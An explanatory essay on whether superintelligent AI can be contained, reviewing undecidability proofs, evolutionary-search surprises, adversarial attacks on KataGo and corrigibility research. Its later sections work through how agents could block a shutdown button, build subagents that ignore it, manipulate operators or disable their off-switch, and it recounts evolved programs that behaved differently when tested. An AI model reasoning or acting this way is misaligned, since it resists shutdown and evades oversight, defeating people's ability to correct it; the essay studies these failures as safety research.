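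People do understand some domains well enough to rule out certain strategies. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions and the molecular physics behind them, so they can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold using non-radioactive chemical reagents. Alchemists once thought this might be possible, and later knowledge removed it from the set of options.

The Fermi paradox provides weaker evidence, a small reason to think that even the most capable agents cannot travel faster than light. The paradox is the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations in such a large universe. If faster-than-light travel were possible, visitors could have come from much farther away, and their absence would be even harder to explain.

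The two sets of arguments are compatible. Physics rules out certain outcomes, while uncontainability concerns the ways of reaching the others. An air conditioner breaks no physical law, and a new way to manipulate a person wouldn't either.

### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also offers a proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable, meaning that people can't predict "precisely and consistently" which actions it will take, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

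This is the Deep Blue argument applied to a superintelligence, and it has the same limits. It shows that a person cannot predict every decision, but any particular decision may be easy to predict. For example, anyone can predict that a superintelligence trying to give correct answers will say that two and two make four. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

Yampolskiy also treats unpredictability and cognitive uncontainability as the same thing, although the rock, paper, scissors example shows that one can occur without the other. Yampolskiy concludes from unpredictability that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, but that would follow only if safety required predicting every action. An engineer can guarantee that a lift will never move with its doors open without predicting which floors people will visit. The proof doesn't address whether anyone can give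 a comparable guarantee for a superintelligence.

### The halting problem and the harming problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) takes a different approach, based on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Deciding this is called the halting problem, and computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

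Alfonseca and colleagues define the "harming problem" as deciding whether running a given program on a given input will harm people. Suppose a checker could always solve it. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so the checker could also determine whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

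The proof is sound, but it covers programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can simulate any program and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that total containment is impossible.

An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), makes the result look less alarming with an example from everyday software. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones with confidence. The 2016 version says it is unclear whether such confidence could extend to a superintelligence. The 2021 version adds that approximate methods might make a checker's error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

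### What undecidability leaves open

The following month, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that undecidability over all programs doesn't prevent designers from proving things about the particular program they want to know about. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

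The remaining dispute is whether a superintelligence would have to run arbitrary programs. CSER argues that engineers could in principle build one that does not, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the proof doesn't rule out safe AI, but they think highly intelligent systems will probably be able to simulate any program, and that large language models already can. They therefore put the burden of proof on engineers.

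Being able to simulate any program is not enough to make a system's safety undecidable. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also simulate any program. For the proof to apply, the system's harmful behaviour must depend on the outcomes of arbitrary programs. A designer might be able to prevent that dependence even in a system that could run such programs.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build such guarantees in from the start. The method begins with components that provably have the desired property and combines them only through operations that preserve it. For example, an ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. This is infeasible in practice because, at 8 bits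 per character, there are about 2 × 10^96 possible 40-character messages.

Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output of the network, and if it rejects one, the system returns an output that the judge is known to accept. Every output that leaves the system is then one the judge accepts. This guarantee can fail if someone runs the network in a loop so that it acts as an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge has only checked single outputs. They suggest forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps.

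They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge, and strong uncontainability makes this much harder. A judge written by people in the 11th century could reject plans to burn down the house, but it would have no basis for telling whether a drawing showed an air conditioner or a similar-looking machine that released poisonous gas. The proof that every output passes the judge would still be correct, but passing would be little evidence that an output was safe.

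Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a self-modifying system will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This seems too strong, because a system that alternates forever between two programs, each already proved safe, keeps changing its behaviour and remains safe. The result does show that a safety certificate for one version doesn't automatically cover the next, so designers would have to restrict which modifications the system can make.

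Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to extend unpredictability to individual systems. They assume that no intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty. If a simple algorithm could predict whether the system would act safely, the system could run that algorithm on itself and learn the result before deliberating, which would contradict the assumption. They admit that they have no argument from first principles for this assumption. It is also doubtful that a safety prediction would reveal enough to cause a contradiction. For example, a cook can be certain that they won't poison their guests and still have to deliberate about what to make.

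The proofs therefore support uncontainability less than their titles suggest. The better evidence is that people don't know all the relevant facts about the world, and a proof about a program's outputs cannot supply those facts.

### Yudkowsky's later versions of the claim

The Arbital pages mostly define uncontainability and discuss when it might arise. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky goes further and asserts that it will arise in any AI powerful enough to do what is needed. He argues that such an AI will consider options that people don't, and that its outputs will affect a world that people only partly understand. People therefore cannot tell from inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

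Yudkowsky also applies the air conditioner example, now set in the 13th century, to human minds. Optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis show that brains can respond to inputs in ways people don't understand well. A superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses, but Yudkowsky expects that it could manipulate its operators by methods they wouldn't understand even if they saw them. On this view, confining an AI and controlling its communications works only if the AI is relatively weak.

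Yudkowsky also argues that the more useful an AI's plan is, the harder it is for people to check. He has in mind a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. If people can't already do this themselves, the AI must know something they don't, so they can't work out all the effects of its plan.

This doesn't hold for every kind of task. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them together. A plan to change the world has no such conclusive test, because its side effects matter too. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore much more plausible for large interventions in the world than for mathematics. He also says that every difficulty on the list could in principle be overcome, given a century and unlimited attempts.

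Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Instead of the medieval householder, they use a blacksmith of a thousand years ago, who builds a refrigerator from a design and is surprised by the cold air. They also use the distinction between moves and outcomes. They think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, though they don't claim to know how, just as someone playing the chess program Stockfish can predict that it will win without knowing its next moves. The argument appears in Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* includes the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics among its topics.

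The chess comparison illustrates the argument well but doesn't prove its conclusion. People expect to lose to Stockfish because it has beaten strong players many times, and no comparable record exists for a superintelligence. Even Stockfish misjudges some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can do nothing useful. A person can see that the game is a draw, but the program rates the position as winning for White until its search nears the point where the game ends after 50 moves without progress.

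### Why a list of forbidden acts cannot be known to be complete

Designers who face an uncontainable agent can't tell whether their list of forbidden acts is complete, because some of the agent's plans have never occurred to them and may be harmful. They can make the list longer, but they still won't know how many harmful plans it leaves out.

A general rule can cover plans that nobody has thought of. "Use no more than ten litres of paint" applies to every possible way of painting a car, and a gauge can measure compliance. However, it prevents only harms that require a lot of paint. "Do not harm anyone" covers every harm, but somebody or something has to recognise harm in an unfamiliar plan. If the agent is strongly uncontainable, people can't reliably do that.

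Uncontainability therefore supports Yudkowsky's rule against relying on what an AI will never discover, but it doesn't imply that designers must plan for an AI that can bring about any outcome. Designers who can't list an AI's strategies may still know that some outcomes are impossible for it, just as someone who can't list every possible 300-page book can still be sure that none of them has a page 301. A car-painting AI that would do harm only if it could travel faster than light fails the omnipotence test, even though its designers have good reason to think the harm will never happen.

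## How far do more capable systems in fact outrun human prediction?

Even an unintelligent search can find options that people have missed. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, work by trial and error, without understanding the problem. They generate candidate designs, score them with a formula called a fitness function, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat the cycle many times.

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers who use evolutionary algorithms for first-hand accounts of results that had surprised them, and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. The collection shows that a weak search can produce such surprises, but it can't show how often they happen, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories.

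In one case, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. Their algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team expected it to find no way to walk without the feet touching the ground, but it found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Some of the searches left the domain that people had in mind, as Arbital's imaginary machine does when it uses its transistors as a radio. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by choosing a square an enormous distance away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

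Searches also find flaws in software that people have used for years. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the points pile up indefinitely. This raised the best score by any algorithm from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues report that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug even though people had played the game for decades.

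### What happened when researchers blocked a surprising strategy

One case shows how hard it can be to rule out unwanted behaviour one strategy at a time. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

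The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs that happened to stop copying when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied quickly everywhere else. When Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal environment, the programs that survived performed the tasks that boosted their speed only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the tasks afterwards.

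Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each program's line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because it directly measured what Ofria cared about. A designer who can do the same for an AI doesn't need a complete list of its strategies, but harm to people is much harder to measure than copying speed.

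These cases support the ordinary form of cognitive uncontainability, in which people fail to think of a strategy. They offer less support for the strong form, because the researchers could usually explain a result after examining it. Lehman and colleagues warn that such explanations make results look more predictable than they were.

### Open problems in mathematics

A search result is more impressive when many experts have been looking for it. In mid-2025, AI systems matched the world's best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, djbinder judged in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that the leading systems had become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, sometimes on their own and sometimes with people.

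On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI reported full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's most expensive consumer service. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying huge numbers of cases. Most of the others were general proofs.

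One paper concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. The full proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models.

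People had missed these proofs even though they had already come up with some of the necessary ideas. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, includes one from Roman Sauer, who had often used a trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The trick appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be, and nobody had found those uses for it before.

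This is good evidence for ordinary uncontainability in mathematics. It also shows a limit to the model's ability, since OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and it produced results on only about 9 per cent.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

A proof can be checked even if no one foresaw it. About 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Checking the steps doesn't require knowing why they were chosen, and the checker can be much simpler than the system that found them.

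A certificate establishes only the statement written in Lean, so people still have to check that this statement matches the original problem. The statement of the zeta function result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for a mismatch. A longer statement with many new definitions would be harder to check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly series on mathematics and AI, reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to translate proofs into a formal language was changing mathematics. If the AI also translates the statement, people need to read that translation with particular care.

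Mathematicians can be confident that a proof works before they understand it, which is evidence against strong uncontainability in this domain. Understanding may come much later. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of what mathematicians could do with the ideas in the 372 results "if and when" they understood them all.

That confidence doesn't carry over to plans for acting in the world, where side effects matter too. Reviewers of such a plan would need a precise definition of acceptable side effects as well as a checker.

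### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Chess allows a more direct test of whether people can understand a superior strategy when they see it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. They compared the lines of play it chose with lines it considered but rejected, then searched its neural network for patterns of internal activity that distinguished the two. They called these patterns concepts.

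One filter kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that were better described by patterns from AlphaZero's games than by patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes a chess position in which White's strongest pieces are well placed to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

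Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per stage | Correct before study | Correct after study |
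|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's calculations and 24 of 52 afterwards. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing the calculations, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles.

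The grandmasters' comments are stronger evidence that they understood the moves. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural square for the bishop, but could explain how the pawn move weakened Black's position after seeing the calculations. In another case, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed a later puzzle based on the same concept. Schut and colleagues concluded that the grandmaster had not learned the concept.

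The results mostly support ordinary uncontainability. Some of the best players in the world missed most of the moves at first, but could often see their point when shown the analysis. However, the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because Schut and colleagues selected teachable ones. The rejected 97.6 per cent aren't necessarily beyond human understanding, because many of the patterns their method finds may, according to Schut and colleagues, represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position.

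### A circuit that engineers could not explain from its wiring

The 
case closest to strong uncontainability in the collection by Lehman and colleagues is Adrian Thompson's experiment on a physical chip. He used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the connections on a reconfigurable chip so that it would distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly.

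Thompson then disabled the parts that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no change, but the chip performed worse. Those parts had apparently been influencing the rest through electromagnetic effects. The circuit also depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip and worked only at laboratory temperatures.

Someone who reviewed the wiring beforehand would probably have judged those parts useless. Like the medieval householder looking at a drawing of an air conditioner, the reviewer would not have considered the effect that made the design work. But the algorithm that produced the design was far less intelligent than Thompson. Strong uncontainability can therefore arise from a blind search through a physical system that people only partly understand.

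Thompson could at least run the chip to find out whether it worked. Carrying out an AI's plan would be a poor way to review it if the plan might cause irreversible harm.

### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one

A more capable system can still lose. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than the best people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to defeat it. These adversaries played by the normal rules, but during training they could consult KataGo's neural network to see how it would respond to any position. KataGo stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses.

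The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to prevent premature passes and trained a new adversary against the protected version.

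The new adversary exploited a different weakness, luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. When the protected version played without search, the adversary won all 1,048 games. When that version examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than any person, the adversary still won 1,007 of 1,052 games. It also won 72 per cent of games against the original KataGo searching 10 million positions per move.

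The adversaries that beat KataGo were poor Go players. Even amateurs, who lose to KataGo, could beat them. Human experts also learned to use the ring strategy without a computer's help, and consistently beat superhuman programs with it.

Additional training against the attack did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports tests of several later defences, including a version built on a different type of neural network, which ring attacks also beat. Human amateurs easily learn to judge these rings correctly. The paper suggests that self-play may cause the weakness, because a program that faces only copies of itself may never learn to do so.

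KataGo's defeats show that a system can be superhuman on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. They also show that uncontainability depends on the observer, since KataGo failed to predict a strategy that people could understand and use. But they give designers only limited reason to hope that people could defeat a dangerous AI. Wang and colleagues could practise against a frozen copy for as long as they liked, whereas people facing a dangerous AI might get only one attempt, and the AI might learn from it.

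The same kind of weakness could also undermine a safeguard. If designers used a very capable AI to judge another AI's plans, a weaker system might find plans that the judge wrongly approved. High average accuracy would not rule this out.

### Limits that skill cannot remove

Some limits follow from the rules of a domain. A chess player with only a king left can't checkmate, so even perfect play can't do better than a draw. Skill helps a player avoid such positions but may not help a player who starts in one.

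Chaos sets another kind of limit, because small differences in a chaotic system's starting conditions grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error is about 1,000 times its original size. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the forecast lasts ten days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately adds only ten days, and a million times more accurately adds only 20.

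A more intelligent agent may build better instruments and use data more efficiently, but it would still need enormous gains in accuracy to predict slightly further ahead. The omnipotence test removes this limit by assuming that the AI knows every fact.

Chaos restricts prediction more than control. A person can balance a broom on one hand without predicting where it will be in a minute, by watching it and correcting its movement. Similarly, an AI that could observe and adjust would need only short forecasts. Chaos might prevent the AI from planning around the weather on a particular day next year, but not from copying itself to another computer this afternoon.

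### Forecasts of AI capability

Designers who can't list an AI's strategies may also struggle to estimate how capable it will be, because recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

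The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at only 7 per cent.

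In August 2025, Todd also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, and models reached 53 per cent a year early.

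Todd gives two main explanations for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new, but the faster rate continued. Todd also misjudged what a steady trend would look like on a percentage scale. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it goes from 2 per cent to 4, 8, 16 and then 32, so a test can seem almost impossible shortly before models do well on it.

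Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by this point. Events moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI capabilities grow especially quickly. This record covers only eighteen months, and many of the errors have a common cause, so it doesn't prove that people will always underestimate AI.

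Expert agreement is a poor basis for a firm upper limit on capability. A designer who relied on the median answer in the 2024 survey would have expected to wait almost 30 years for a kind of result that arrived in less than two. The forecasts don't directly measure uncontainability, however, because someone can predict a test score correctly without knowing how the AI will reach it.

### How well games and proofs represent the open world

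AI can outrun people more easily in games and mathematics than in most other fields. AlphaZero could play games against itself quickly, and the rules determined the result of each one. A program working on a proof can test many possible steps without waiting for a laboratory, a supplier or a government. In most practical work, experiments take longer and their results are harder to interpret. The same systems would therefore probably gain power elsewhere more slowly than they progress in mathematics.

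Simulations can make a search look more powerful than it is. Lehman and colleagues describe an algorithm that seemed to have found an almost perfect way to stop aircraft landing on a ship. It applied forces so large that the simulator could not store them and sometimes recorded them as zero. On a real ship, those forces would have been disastrous. An AI that plans with a flawed model of the world could similarly produce surprising plans that don't work, though they might still do harm.

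Games and proofs are also unusually easy for people to check, so evidence from them probably understates how hard it would be to recognise a dangerous plan involving biology, electronics or human psychology. None of the experiments tested whether an AI could manipulate people by methods they wouldn't recognise, which is one of Yudkowsky's main examples of strong uncontainability.

Thompson's chip is a better guide to this part of the problem because it was a physical object with effects its designer had not considered. It passed every test at the laboratory's normal temperature, so an engineer who relied on those tests would have had no warning that it would fail in a colder room.

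## Which shutdown designs survive the test?

If people can't list all the strategies open to a capable AI, they can't list all its ways around an off-switch either. Researchers have therefore tried to design goals that give the AI no reason to look for a way around it. Soares and colleagues point out in their 2015 paper on corrigibility that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. Problems begin when a fairly intelligent agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers or building new agents without buttons.

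### What a shutdown button requires

The 2015 paper uses a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written an ordinary utility function, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown function that rewards the agent for switching off. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

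1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five. They also thought a corrigible agent should repair its safety measures when they break, or at least report the damage.

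Arbital's list also requires the AI to want the button to exist and to reflect its operators' decisions. The AI must not want a press to lead to anything other than an orderly suspension.

Adding these wants one at a time tends to replace one problem with another. If the coffee robot values having a button, it keeps the button but stops people from pressing it. If it values the button being pressed whenever its owner wants that, it tries to stop the owner from wanting it. If it values shutting down after a press, it may build a second robot to fetch the coffee. An AI that never thought about the button would avoid these problems, but the best explanation of what the AI observes includes the button, and according to Arbital there is no known general way to keep the AI from finding that explanation.

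### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to try.

Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task and 1 for shutting down when its shutdown button is pressed, and the button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If it blocks the button, it scores 10, so it would give up almost 4.5 points to block it. If a correction of 9 is added to the score for shutting down, both outcomes are worth 10, and the agent gains nothing by blocking the button or pressing it.

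A fixed correction stops working when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins the lottery and can now score 100 on its task, a shutdown is still worth only 10, so it has a reason to block the button again. Soares and colleagues therefore calculate the correction separately for each action a:

correction(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

U_N is the ordinary utility function and U_S is the shutdown function. E is the expected value, given the action and whether anyone presses the button. After the lottery win, the correction rises to 99 and the agent is indifferent again.

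They proved that an agent with this correction shuts down after a press and would not accept even a tiny loss just to make a press more or less likely. It therefore meets the first requirement and seems to meet the next two.

### What indifference leaves out

The same correction removes any reason for the agent to build machines that obey the shutdown button. For example, if the agent has to write software to control construction machinery, and software that ignores the button is slightly quicker to write, the agent would write that version.

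| | Software obeys the button | Software ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 8.99 | 1,010 |
| Total if somebody presses | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. A disastrous shutdown does not lower its score, because the correction grows to offset the loss. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent makes this choice no matter how small the saving or how bad the shutdown score. They could not just tell it to preserve the button above all else, because it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

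Indifference doesn't protect the shutdown button either. An indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button, and would take a working one apart if it had a use for the wire.

They also found that the agent might cause its own shutdown to avoid bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails, so its expected score from just watching the coin is 5. The agent could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected ordinary score given no press is 10. The correction raises the score for a shutdown to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might plan to do something destructive whenever its luck was bad, so that people would press the button for it.

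An omnipotent agent would have no use for the arm, because it could make the coin land heads. The coin problem therefore arises only when the agent's power is limited, so the omnipotence test doesn't detect it.

Unlimited power guarantees a different failure, in which the agent brings about whatever outcome its ordinary goal ranks highest, just as it would without the button. The programmers added the button because that goal might be flawed. The agent won't resist a press, but its indifference gives it no reason to reject the highest-ranked outcome, even if that outcome destroys the button or leaves nobody alive to press it.

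### Attempts to repair indifference

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several other versions. In one, the agent calculates as if the button had a fixed 25 per cent chance of being pressed, so it sees no point in trying to change that chance. This agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as if the ticket had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

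Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered having the agent look for an action that is still best when the agent uses the true probability of a press given that action. Sometimes there is no such action. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth, and the agent starts with a 10 per cent chance of a press. By promising to press the button only if the asteroid hits, the agent seems to cut the chance of a collision to 10 per cent. But that promise makes a press 99 per cent likely. When the agent recalculates with that figure, the opposite promise looks better, and the choice keeps reversing with each recalculation. Olah and Taylor instead proposed a version that breaks the link between the button and its causes inside the calculation. Arbital suggests that this agent would misbehave too, because ignoring real correlations could lead it to treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

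Even with a perfect way of combining the two functions, designers would still have to write the shutdown function. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if someone presses the button while it is putting up a building. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days. The details of the shutdown function matter more as the agent becomes more powerful, because it can then bring about whatever outcome the function ranks highest.

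A commenter on Arbital's page objected that indifference treats a symptom. People usually study corrigibility in the hope that an AI could have some intellectual humility, and an indifferent agent has none. It accepts a shutdown because shutting down and continuing score equally, and it learns nothing about its goal from someone wanting to stop it.

### Deferring to people out of uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, gives the robot a reason to learn from a press of its off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once and bypass the person, tell the person about the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

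Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the plan whenever it is bad. The robot waits and leaves its switch alone. The paper writes the incentive to wait as

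Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the plan's value to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it. Here Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. If the person never makes mistakes, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

The robot has to allow for human mistakes. Let p be the probability, at least one half, that the robot gives to the plan being good, and q the probability that the person judges it correctly. In this example, acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p + q − 1), so waiting is better only if q is greater than p. A robot that is 60 per cent confident in its plan defers to anyone who is right more than 60 per cent of the time, but if its confidence rises to 99 per cent, the person must be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a case where not deferring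 is sensible: a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off-switch.

They also worked out the incentive for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The robot estimates the plan's value as μ, and the variance σ² measures its uncertainty. π′ measures how strongly the person's permission responds to the plan's real value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait, while human error weakens it. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything, because that would make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

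*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that even an agent that shares the person's goals may resist shutdown when it has private information.

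### What happens when the uncertainty goes away

An omniscient robot knows whether its plan is good, so p is 1. Acting on a good plan is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10q, so the robot bypasses any person who sometimes makes mistakes. If the person never makes mistakes, the two options are equal, and the robot will still act without them if waiting has even the slightest disadvantage. The incentive to defer disappears well before the robot is omniscient, as soon as its judgement is better than the person's.

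The robot may disable its switch even earlier, while it is still uncertain, if it expects to learn more later. Suppose the 60 per cent robot can disable its switch, study people until it knows whether the plan is good, and then decide. If studying doesn't reduce the payoff, this is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting for a person who is right 95 per cent of the time is worth 10 × (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 5.5, so the robot disables its switch. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges the limitation that the person's decision is the only source of information in its model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as one of the conditions on which the whole result depends.

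Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that has learned everything it can about its goal has no further reason to defer, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI can foresee this and resist shutdown from the start.

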